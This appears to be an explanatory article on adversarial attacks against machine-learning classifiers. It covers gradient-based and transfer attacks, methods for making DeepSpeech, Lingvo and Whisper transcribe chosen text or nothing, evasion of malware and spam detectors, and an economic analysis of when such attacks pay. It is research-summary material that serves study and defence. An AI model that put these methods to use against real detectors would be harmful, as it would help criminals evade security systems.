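# Adversarial attacks on speech recognition and malware detection, and when attacks pay

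## How a classifier can be fooled

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to make the model err by altering its input. A faint hiss added to a recording may make a speech recogniser transcribe a sentence nobody spoke, and harmless text added to a malicious program's file may get it past a malware detector. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation. The idea is older than today's neural networks, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when they found that networks that recognised images well would misclassify a picture after changes people could hardly see.

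### From input to decision

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A malware detector has two classes, benign and malicious. A speech recogniser is built around a classifier that takes each slice of sound, about 20 milliseconds long, and gives every character a probability. A later step assembles the characters into words.

The input reaches the model as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, the air pressure at successive instants, or measurements taken from a file. The model combines these with its parameters to produce a score. The parameters are numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the model's outputs mostly agree with the correct labels on a large set of examples. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes the two-class case,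 in which the model computes a single number g(x) for the input x, and the file counts as legitimate if that number is below zero and as malicious otherwise. With more classes, the model computes one score for each. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one (scores of 2 and 0 become 88% and 12%), and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

The label leaves out most of the information in the score. Files that score −0.01 and −5 both pass as legitimate, although a tiny change could push the first over the threshold for malware. An attacker who can see the score can therefore tell whether a change helps long before the label changes.

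### The attacker's problem

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) counts an altered input as an adversarial example only if the model is right about the original, the model is wrong about the altered version, and the true class is the same for both. The last condition matters a good deal for malware, because someone who gets a file past the detector by removing its malicious code has produced a harmless file, which the detector has labelled correctly.

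Write x for the original input, d for the perturbation, f for the model and t for the output that the attacker wants. The general problem is then to find a d such that

f(x + d) = t, with the size of d no greater than ε,

where ε (epsilon) is a limit set in advance. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular t, and untargeted if any wrong output will do. With two classes this comes to the same thing. In speech it does not, since garbling a transcript is far easier than dictating it.

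*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes both this version and another common one, in which there is no limit and the goal is to find the smallest d that works. Szegedy and colleagues used the second version but could not solve it exactly for a neural network. So they replaced the requirement f(x + d) = t with a loss, a number that shrinks as the output approaches t, and searched for a d that minimized a weighted sum of the loss and the perturbation's size.

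Biggio and colleagues, who tested their attack on malicious PDF files, kept the limit on how much a file could change and searched within it for the lowest possible score. They argued that an attack should do more than barely cross the threshold, because a defender could then block it by shifting the threshold slightly. Searching for a low score can lead to inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the attacker's estimate of the score is unreliable, so they added a term that draws the altered file towards known legitimate ones.

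This requires a way to measure the size of a perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three measures that researchers commonly use for images: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the largest change to any single pixel. The paper acknowledges that none matches human perception perfectly. Other kinds of input need other measures. For malware, Carlini's *Adversarial attacks that matter* drops the image measures altogether. Nobody looks at a program's bytes to see whether they have changed, so the perturbation can be large.

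### Many small changes

The effect of a small perturbation is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where b is a constant. Take a grey picture of 125 by 128 pixels, which makes 16,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A second of speech at 16,000 samples a second gives a list of the same length. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who wants a lower score darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.005 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every pixel then lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, and together they lower it by

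16,000 × 0.00005 = 0.8.

A picture's score falls from 0.5 to −0.3, which changes its class. No pixel's value has changed by more than half a percent of the range from black to white, a difference nobody would notice.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that changing each input by at most ε can shift the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Adding pixels therefore increases the possible shift without increasing the change to any one pixel. Pictures and recordings consist of very many numbers, so an attacker can shift their scores the most with small changes.

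Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, the 16,000 contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.00005 times the square root of 16,000, or about 0.006. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast with handwritten digits. A classifier was still right about half the time when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, designed for the particular model, reduced its accuracy to zero.

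Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the method on a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel's value by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change that large is plainly visible, though a person can still read the digits. It had to be large because these pictures have only 784 pixels, so there are far fewer small shifts to add up.

### The gradient

In the linear model, the attacker can read from the weights which way to move each input. A neural network has no single weight for each input, because the numbers pass through many nonlinear layers, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. The gradient lists, for each input number, how fast the score (or the loss) changes when that number alone changes slightly. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights.

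Computing it is cheap. Training already relies on a procedure called backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to find how the loss depends on each parameter. An attacker runs the same procedure but holds the parameters still and asks how the loss depends on each input. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method then takes one step,

d = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x),

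where the loss measures the error on the correct label, so that every input moves by exactly ε in the direction that makes the error worse. With ε at 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A gradient describes the slope only near the current point, and later attacks therefore take many small steps and compute it afresh after each.

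The linear picture may not fully explain the weakness of neural networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network behaves linearly between an input and its adversarial version, and found the network less linear in that direction than in a random one. Two newer papers examine superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so that changing one feature disturbs others. Experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggest that this overlap is at least one cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is sufficient for the weakness but not necessary, and that it complements older explanations. The worked example above is therefore best read as showing how small changes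 can add up, not as a theory of every network, though an attacker needs only the gradient and can do without such a theory.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the model to compute a gradient exactly. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. The literature uses both terms loosely. Apruzzese and colleagues found papers in which a white-box attacker knows the training data and others in which the attacker does not.

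A query is an input that an attacker submits to the target to see its response. If the response includes a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. Changing one number at a time would take about 16,000 queries to estimate a single gradient for the picture above. Better methods typically need under 1,000 queries for a whole attack, according to NIST, and some use only the label.

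The other route is to attack through a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target that the attacker controls. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients, which are fully known, to make an adversarial example for it, then submits that example to the target. If the target misclassifies it too, the example has transferred. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) collected a small set of inputs, queried the target for labels and trained a surrogate on the answers. They then used the surrogate to choose further inputs to label, and repeated the cycle. A commercial image classifier run by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting examples, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%.

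An attacker cannot count on transfer, however. In Szegedy and colleagues' first tests, on small digit classifiers, the transfer rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models. In speech recognition, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) found in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, that examples made with gradients almost never transferred, even between two copies of a recogniser with the same design, training data and initial random seeds.

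Recent work has narrowed that finding without overturning it. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), untargeted perturbations transferred between recognisers of the same family and raised the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words spoken) from 2% to as much as 19%. They were ineffective against Whisper, a recogniser of a different design. *TransferBreaker* (2026) examines the now common case where a company trains a public speech model a little further on its own data. Perturbations made on the public model worked on the private one almost as well as a white-box attack would. Progress is clearer for images. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues attacked ten leading commercial models that read both pictures and text. Their attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, without querying the targets while making the images, compared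 with 36.2% for an earlier method using the same surrogates.

### The model and the system around it

All of these attacks, and those that follow, are evasion attacks, which change the model's input but leave the model as it is. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the trained model has a fault. Security practitioners often use "evasion" for any way past a detector, but the narrower meaning applies here.

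Outside the laboratory, an attacker rarely faces a model alone. Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish the model from the machine-learning system, which also includes the rules, checks, other models and people around it. Some inputs never reach a model because a simple rule catches them first by matching them against a list of known threats. The group reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, and only a fifth included experiments on real systems.

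One account of spam detection at Facebook describes four layers, only the last of which examines the content of a post. The first looks for signs that a script is acting, which is enough to stop attacks that depend on rapid repeated queries. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third looks for patterns of activity that ordinary users do not show. The last uses the image and text classifiers familiar from research papers. A spammer has to get through all four and, if blocked, usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. The same post may lead to a ban, a puzzle to solve or no visible reaction.

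Apruzzese and colleagues call a system invisible when the people subject to it cannot easily observe it. They may learn of a decision late or never, or be unable to connect it with anything they did. For example, someone who makes a phishing page (a fake login page that collects passwords) may have to subscribe to a security company's product and wait to see whether the page is added to its blocklist. A method that needs 1,000 queries is of little use if each answer takes a day. Every such obstacle adds to what an attacker must spend before earning anything.

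An attacker can also target parts of a system outside the model. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the step that shrinks a picture before classification. The attacker prepares a picture that turns into a different one when the system shrinks it, so the attack works even though the model labels the new picture correctly.

Altering speech or program files involves different constraints from altering images. A perturbation added to audio must still work after the filtering and feature extraction that precede the model, and sometimes after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone in a room. An altered program must still run and do what its author intended, which rules out many of the small adjustments found by following a gradient.

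## The attacker's profit condition

An attacker who wants money has to consider how much an attack costs, how often it will work and how much a success brings in. Most research on adversarial examples measures how often an attack fools a model and assumes that somebody will want to use it. A smaller body of work treats the attacker as a business and derives a simple rule for when another attempt is worth making.

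### A spammer's budget

The approach goes back to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which describes spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with costs and gains. The filter is a linear classifier that weights each word according to how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The spammer can lower a message's score by adding words typical of legitimate mail, but each added word has a cost. The spammer therefore looks for the lowest-cost changes that bring the score under the spam threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

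Dalvi and colleagues set the value of a delivered message at 20 units and the cost of each added word at 1. Suppose a message scores 6 points over the filter's threshold and each available word lowers the score by half a point. Twelve words will get it through, and the spammer gains 20 − 12 = 8. A message 12 points over would need 24 words, which cost more than delivery is worth, so the spammer sends it unaltered and the filter blocks it.

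One experiment used 2,893 emails, of which 481 were spam. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when the spammer changed nothing, all 481 when the spammer added words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. A filter that anticipated the added words missed only 93, so the spammer no longer gained anything by adding them.

The spammer in this game knows the filter perfectly, and a disguise never fails. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and made learning about the filter part of the attack. An attacker who has to guess will sometimes fail, so the profit condition must include a success rate.

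### The break-even success rate

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, supply one. A successful attempt brings the attacker a gain G. A failed one brings a loss L, for instance because it teaches the defender to recognise the attacker. Every attempt also costs O, mainly computing time and any fee the target charges per query. If a share s of attempts succeed, the average attempt earns

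sG − (1 − s)L − O.

Collecting the terms with s gives s(G + L) − L − O, which is above zero when

s > (O + L) / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. For example, if a fraudster gains $200 from each success, loses a $10 account with each failure and spends $2 on every attempt, the break-even rate is 12/210, or 5.7%. At a success rate of 20%, an attempt earns 40 − 8 − 2 = $30 on average, while at 5% it loses an average of $1.50.

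If G is smaller than O, the break-even rate is above 100% and even an attack that never fails loses money. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that companies often use malware classifiers where attackers have little reason to evade them. For example, some classifiers sort malicious files that have already served the attacker's purpose and send them to the right analyst.

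The success rate has to count only attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, which is a stricter test than fooling the model. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays. If the company recovers without paying, the attacker has evaded the detector but earned nothing. If a malicious file gets past the detector 80% of the time and one in ten infected victims pays, the success rate is 8%, although a paper about the attack would probably report 80%.

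### Why the model says to attack

Samsinger and colleagues argue that the break-even rate is close to zero in practice. They expect attackers to lose almost nothing by failing, because most crimes of this kind go unpunished, and to gain much more from a success than an attempt costs. If the fraudster above lost nothing by failing and spent two cents on each attempt, one success in 10,000 would break even. They conclude that "every rational adversary will always attack" if an attack has even a slight chance of success.

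That conclusion depends on how the model handles the start-up cost, I. The paper's own list of such costs is long: gathering intelligence about the target, stealing the model or collecting data to train a surrogate, buying hardware and software, and paying people with the right skills. After N attempts the attacker has made

N × [sG − (1 − s)L − O] − I.

However, in the model, an attacker who decides not to attack also pays I. The attacker therefore chooses between the amount above and −I. The start-up cost cancels, so the decision depends only on the sign of the bracket.

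The assumption is partly justified, because attackers spend time investigating a target and building a prototype before they know whether an attack is worthwhile, and they cannot get that time back. The rule is correct for someone who already owns a working tool. But someone who is still deciding whether to build one can walk away and lose nothing, so the earnings from all N attempts must exceed I. Samsinger and colleagues themselves list the assumption as open to dispute.

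The model also has no cheaper alternative to the attack. In the case the paper works out in detail, the attacker chooses only between one attack and no attack. The general version allows several attacks but assigns them all the same start-up cost, which removes the main advantage of a simple method.

### Adding start-up costs and a cheaper method

Suppose the fraudster's 20% success rate comes from an elaborate attack that costs $60,000 to develop. It earns $30 an attempt, so the fraudster needs 2,000 attempts to recover that money. A plain method costs $1,000 to set up and works 8% of the time. It earns only $16 − $9.20 − $2 = $4.80 an attempt, but recovers its setup cost after 209 attempts.

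| Attempts | Profit from the elaborate method | Profit from the plain method |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −$45,000 | $1,400 |
| 1,000 | −$30,000 | $3,800 |
| 2,000 | $0 | $8,600 |
| 2,340 | $10,200 | $10,232 |
| 5,000 | $90,000 | $23,000 |

The elaborate method earns $25.20 more per attempt and costs $59,000 more to set up, so it comes out ahead only after about 2,340 attempts. Both success rates are above 5.7%, so the break-even rate alone would recommend either method and could not choose between them. With the subscript 1 for the elaborate method and 2 for the plain one, the elaborate method is the better choice if

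N × [(s₁ − s₂)(G + L) − (O₁ − O₂)] > I₁ − I₂.

The attacker can't increase N indefinitely. Samsinger and colleagues assume that an attacker controls only a fraction of the inputs a classifier receives, and suggest that this may realistically be as low as 1%. At 1%, if the fraudster's target handles 100,000 inputs before it is replaced, the fraudster gets 1,000 attempts. They would then make $3,800 with the plain method and lose $30,000 with the elaborate one.

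Gilmer and colleagues had already asked whether an attacker with a given aim would choose an adversarial example. A standard case in the research they reviewed is a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Designing the alterations takes effort and expertise, and they may not transfer to the model in the car. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

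The attacker's easiest method is to submit an unaltered input and hope that the model gets it wrong. Its success rate is the model's error rate on such inputs, which for the 2004 spam filter was 94 out of 481, or about 20%. An estimate of what a perturbation gains the attacker should therefore count only the successes it adds. Crude changes can also work surprisingly well. Gilmer and colleagues took a digit classifier trained to withstand small perturbations and drew a line at a random angle across each picture. They needed a median of six queries to find an error, and no knowledge of the model.

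An attacker could also use ordinary hacking instead of attacking the model. The security specialist Bruce Schneier notes in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020) that someone who broke into an image-recognition system could swap the labels for "gun" and "turtle", which is far easier than designing an object that the model confuses. But he adds that attacking the model might still be the better choice, because it uses the system as intended, which is safer than breaking in, and may scale better than hacking one computer at a time. In the formula, these advantages mean a smaller L and a larger N.

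Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the Gilmer paper, departs from the others' view in one passage. He argues that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The best economic argument for building a method that produces errors on demand is that an attacker can spread its start-up cost over thousands of attempts, while a lucky unaltered input may work once.

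Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024), in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, extended the earlier game to any number of attacks and defences. They measured the success rates and computing costs of four attacks, in several variations, against three model designs. Some cheap attacks that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice turned out to be feasible. These included universal perturbations, where the attacker computes one change and adds it to many inputs, and transfer attacks that take only a few optimisation steps. So an attacker can rationally choose a cheaper method even among attacks that rely on optimisation, and even if computing is the only cost.

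### The cost of engineering

Computing may be a small part of an attacker's costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a July 2022 Twitter discussion among researchers and practitioners about why the antivirus company Sophos did not treat adversarial examples as a priority. Konstantin Berlin, the company's head of AI, argued that cybercrime is a business and that the expensive part of an adversarial example is engineering a tool "that can create a diverse set of attacks with no obvious watermarks", rather than the optimisation.

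An algorithm may quickly find bytes that lower a detector's score, but somebody still has to write a tool that inserts them into many different programs without breaking any. That tool may leave a watermark, a trace that all its files share. If every file contains the same recognisable padding, for example, the defender can block them all with one rule, without changing the model.

In the profit condition, O includes the cost of optimisation and I includes the cost of engineering. One more attempt can therefore cost next to nothing, as Samsinger and colleagues say, even though the attack is expensive to engineer, as Berlin says. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which considers what knowledge each kind of attack requires, likewise finds adversarial attacks "less probable in most business contexts".

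Researchers often measure the cost of an attack in queries, which leaves out human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which entrants had to disguise ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. One person working alone succeeded within 12 days and used 608 queries. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but finished on day 42, the last day, and may well have done several times as much work. A third entrant made 9,982 queries, apparently with an automated method that needed little human effort. At one cent per query, those would cost about $100, less than a day's pay for a specialist.

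An attacker who can copy or buy somebody else's tool avoids most of the engineering. In this example, that would help the fraudster more than a much better algorithm. If the elaborate method cost $10,000 to set up instead of $60,000, it would become more profitable than the plain one after about 360 attempts. If it still cost $60,000 but its success rate doubled to 40%, that would take about 880 attempts.

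### How long an attack lasts

All these figures assume that the method keeps working. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks "within a few hours" if they were used at scale, forcing the attacker to rewrite the tool. At 100 attempts a day, the hypothetical fraudster needs 20 days to recover the $60,000. A block at the end of the first day would leave a loss of $57,000, compared with $520 for the plain method.

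Berlin's bet is a prediction from a company that sells the defence, not a measurement. Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that it concerns attacks at scale, whereas attackers in research papers tend to be subtle. Battista Biggio, lead author of the attack on PDF files described earlier, replied in the same discussion that the researchers wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others, and had never thought of bypassing a real antivirus product. An attacker who makes few attempts might go unnoticed for longer, but the income from those attempts must cover the whole start-up cost. At ten attempts a day, an attacker would need more than six months to make 2,000.

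A patch rarely makes the attacker's whole tool useless. Suppose each patch forces the fraudster to spend $15,000 on repairs. If the elaborate method earns $30 an attempt, it must last for 500 attempts between patches to cover the repairs, and about 595 to earn more than a plain method that needs no repairs.

An old trick can also become useful again. Dalvi and colleagues let their filter and spammer adapt to each other over many rounds, and the two never reached a stable state. Once the spammer had added certain innocent words to its messages, the retrained filter stopped counting those words as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, the filter went back to counting them as signs of legitimate mail, and the cycle repeated.

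Gilmer and colleagues found no real case in which an attacker needed a perturbation that people could not see, but they accept that a less visible attack may last longer and be easier to deny. Subtlety can therefore be worth extra effort, but their cheque fraud example shows that it does not always help. An attacker might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank employee who looks at the image will see that the amounts differ, and the bank will reverse the payment sooner than it might with an ordinary forgery.

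Some attackers make money before they are detected. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) let the attacker keep the reward R even after detection, but subtract a detection cost D for the future attacks the attacker can no longer make. If q is the probability of detection, the attack pays when R > qD. Their example is a malicious app that makes money in an online store until the store removes it. If the app earns $200 before removal, and removal ends a developer account worth $1,000 in future earnings, the attack pays when the chance of detection is below 20%. If the attacker loses only the $50 price of a new account, the attack pays even when detection is certain, so the attacker doesn't need to fool the classifier.

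### Attackers who want something else

The gain need not be money. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who post intimate pictures to harass someone, and trolls who want forbidden content of any kind to appear on a social network. The condition still applies if G stands for the most the attacker would pay for a success. N often changes, because a harasser may need only one picture to get through.

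With the fraudster's costs and success rates, an attacker who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds will, on average, make 12.5 attempts with the plain method and spend $1,140, including the start-up cost. The elaborate method takes only five attempts on average but costs $60,050. For an attacker who gets only one attempt, the elaborate method raises the probability of success from 8% to 20% for an extra $59,000, which is worth paying if a success is worth more than about $490,000.

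Few private attackers would value one success so highly, though an intelligence agency might. But Schneier observes that even the US National Security Agency, which has the expertise to hack into anyone's computer, doesn't have the budget to hack everyone's, so it has to choose its targets. It can also choose its methods, which include breaking into the computer that runs a model.

At the other extreme, some people attack for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects whether a photo shows a hot dog. The users fooled it with pictures such as a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without special knowledge of machine learning. They got a joke to share online and spent almost no effort or money.

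Researchers have different incentives. As Schneier remarks, complex mathematical attacks make good academic papers. A single working demonstration can be enough for a paper, while a familiar trick is hard to publish even if it works well. So a researcher can have good reason to spend months on an attack that would lose a thief money.

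## Making DeepSpeech and Whisper write a chosen sentence

An attacker who knows a speech recogniser's parameters can alter a recording so that it sounds almost the same to a listener but the recogniser transcribes it as a sentence the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did this to Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural recogniser. Earlier attacks on ordinary recordings could only make a recogniser output phrases that sounded similar to the original. In all the attacks below, the attacker submits the altered file directly instead of playing it through a loudspeaker.

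### From sound to text

DeepSpeech first cuts a recording into short frames, 50 for each second of sound. The sound hardly changes within a frame, so a few numbers can describe it.

Abdullah and colleagues describe the usual way to compute those numbers. A Fourier transform measures how much energy the frame contains at each frequency. A filter modelled on human hearing gives more weight to the frequencies that carry speech, and a logarithm approximates how people perceive loudness. A final transformation keeps the few numbers that hold most of the information. Engineers designed these formulas by hand, but an attacker can still compute gradients through them back to the individual samples.

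A neural network then processes the frames in order, carrying forward a summary of the earlier frames. For each frame it outputs 28 probabilities: one for each letter, one for the space, and one for a "blank", which stands for no character. People say far fewer than 50 characters a second, so the same letter usually fills several frames in a row. The decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "bb-eee-" becomes "be", while "bb-ee-e" becomes "bee", because a blank separates the two runs of e's.

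Many rows of symbols can reduce to the same text, and the text's probability is the sum of the probabilities of those rows. For example, a clip might have two frames, each with probability 0.4 for the letter "a" and 0.6 for the blank, written "-". The most likely row is two blanks, at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which gives an empty transcript. But three rows reduce to "a": "aa" at 0.16, "a-" at 0.24 and "-a" at 0.24, for a total of 0.64. A greedy decoder takes the most likely symbol in each frame, so it returns an empty transcript. A beam-search decoder follows several candidate texts at once and would return "a".

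The CTC loss used in training is the negative logarithm of the text's total probability, or about 0.45 for "a" in this example. It falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. During training the text is what the speaker said, but an attacker can substitute any other sentence.

OpenAI's Whisper has a different last stage. It converts audio into frequency features in 30-second chunks, then generates the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It selects each token from a vocabulary of more than 50,000, based partly on the tokens it has already generated, and stops when it produces a special end marker. Its output doesn't need collapsing, but attackers have a new target in the end marker.

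### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner searched for a perturbation d that minimises

|d|² + c × loss(x + d, t), with the loudness of d no greater than τ,

where x is the recording, t is the chosen sentence, |d|² is the sum of the squared changes to the samples, and c sets how much the sentence matters compared with quietness. The search begins with a generous limit τ. Each time it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the limit and continues until it can find nothing quieter.

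The search took up to 5,000 small steps. One large step along the gradient is often enough to fool an image classifier. With DeepSpeech, it could garble a transcript but not produce a chosen sentence, because the model's response to changes in the sound was too nonlinear.

They measured loudness in decibels relative to the original:

loudness of d = 20 × log₁₀(largest change to any sample ÷ largest sample in the recording).

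If the recording peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 282, this gives 20 × log₁₀(0.0282) = −31 decibels. Carlini and Wagner got this average in their main test, which used 100 recordings and ten wrong sentences for each. They compare it to the difference in loudness between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. All 1,000 attempts produced the exact sentence, with no misspellings. The perturbations were between −15 and −45 decibels in 95% of cases. At −15 decibels, the perturbation peaks at 18% of the recording's peak, which a listener would probably notice.

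Making one altered clip took about an hour on a single graphics card. The card could process ten clips at once, which reduced the average time to a few minutes per clip.

Each extra character in the chosen sentence added about 0.1 decibels to the perturbation. Erasing speech was much easier than replacing it. A perturbation below −45 decibels could turn any phrase into an empty transcript. This partly explains why long recordings were easier to alter than short ones, since the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit and keep those that do. Getting classical music transcribed as speech was harder, and took 20,000 steps and an average perturbation of −20 decibels.

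Carlini and Wagner also found a way to make the perturbation quieter. The CTC loss keeps rewarding changes to characters that are already right, so they wrote a loss that ignores a character once it is the most likely one in its frame. This lowered the perturbation's average level to −38 decibels, but the new loss guaranteed the exact sentence only with a greedy decoder. Beam search also counts other sequences of symbols, and it often returned the sentence with a few errors.

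Random noise too faint to affect the transcript of ordinary speech stopped the altered files from being transcribed as the chosen sentence. An attacker could design a file to survive such noise, but the added sound had to be about 10 decibels louder. For a file to survive MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 decibels louder. None of the files worked when somebody played them aloud.

### Hiding the change under louder sounds

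A quiet change can still be audible. In a listening test reported in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), 66% of listeners heard noise in files made with the 2018 method. Qin and colleagues' own method relies on auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. For each short stretch of the recording, they calculated how loud an added sound could be at each frequency before people would hear it.

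They then replaced the overall limit on loudness with a penalty for exceeding this threshold. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, a perturbation of 46 decibels there adds 6 to the penalty, and one of 38 adds nothing. The perturbation can therefore contain a lot of energy if louder speech covers it. Meeting both aims at once was difficult, so they first found a small perturbation that produced the sentence and then moved its energy below the threshold. They increased the penalty's weight whenever the perturbation still produced the sentence and reduced it when it didn't.

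Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a more modern recogniser than DeepSpeech. They altered 1,000 recordings, each to make Lingvo transcribe a different sentence of similar length, and succeeded every time. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

Eighty people recruited online took the listening test, wearing headphones and replaying the clips if they wished. Of those who heard a single clip, 23% reported noise in the new altered files and 19% in unaltered recordings, which was not a statistically significant difference. Listeners given an altered clip and its original picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They judged such pairs identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same file and 24% for the 2018 method. Listeners are therefore unlikely to notice the alteration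 unless they also have the original, and even then they notice it only sometimes.

Both attacks are now outdated. They required access to the parameters of speech recognisers that much larger ones such as Whisper have since replaced. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio.

### Attacks on Whisper

Whisper copes well with background noise and unfamiliar kinds of recording, but Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that this does not protect it from deliberate perturbations. With white-box access, they could fool Whisper models of every size on a large majority of inputs, either by garbling the transcript or by making the model write a chosen sentence. Whisper resisted the garbling no better than older recognisers did.

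The usual measure of garbling is the word error rate. Suppose someone says "please send the money to my sister today" and the transcript reads "please sent money to my sister to day". "Sent" has replaced "send", "the" is missing, "to" has replaced "today", and "day" is extra. Four errors in eight spoken words give a rate of 50%. An empty transcript scores 100%, and one with many invented words can score more. The measure weights all words equally, so leaving "not" out of "do not pay the second invoice" gives an error rate of only 17%.

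Whisper's end marker makes an empty transcript easy to produce. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper stop before writing anything. The attacker places it before the speech instead of mixing it in. The same sound works for any recording, so silencing another one takes almost no extra work.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tried to make the sound less noticeable, using two of Whisper's smallest English models. The original work had limited the sound to 0.02, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. A limit of 0.005 still silenced 97.9% of clips on the larger model and all of them on the smaller, but at 0.0025 those figures fell to 9% and 74% respectively.

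They then relaxed the aim from complete to partial suppression, allowing the end marker to come anywhere among the first few tokens. On the smaller model they report a word error rate of 97% at a limit of just 0.00125, though only 9% of the transcripts were empty. The 97% figure is hard to accept because the average transcript length fell only from 122 to 110, and a score for overlap with the correct text only from 0.65 to 0.56. On the larger model, where training had not converged, partial suppression did worse than complete suppression. Together, these results are weak evidence that partial suppression is the better attack.

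Wong and Shen also tested a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies from the recording before Whisper processes it. It weakened the attack most when it cut off frequencies above 6.5 to 7 kilohertz, while a form of compression common in telephone networks made no difference. They tested the filter only on the smaller model, against complete suppression, and with an attacker who did not know about it. An attacker who knew about the filter could include it in the optimisation, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression, and look for a sound that works at lower frequencies.

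A newer attack makes Whisper write longer transcripts instead of silencing it. Whisper writes one token at a time, so a longer transcript takes more computation. *MORE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) first pushes the transcript away from the correct text and then encourages repetition, doubling the target length at intervals. A single altered file then yields a wrong transcript that is much longer and slower to produce than those from earlier attacks.

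### Attacking an unknown recogniser

OpenAI has published Whisper's parameters, but many companies keep theirs secret. An attacker without the parameters can try querying the system repeatedly instead. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier methods that needed about 1,500 to 300,000 queries to alter one clip. At one cent per query, that would cost $15 to $3,000 per clip, and a long run of nearly identical queries is easy to notice. The attacker could avoid both problems if a file altered to fool a surrogate model also fooled the target.

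Abdullah and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against transfer. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in their random starting points. They used Carlini and Wagner's method to make 17,243 altered files from 98 recordings, with target sentences such as "transfer money to my account". None of the files produced its target sentence on another copy, even among the ten most likely transcripts. A different gradient method gave the same result with 239,968 files.

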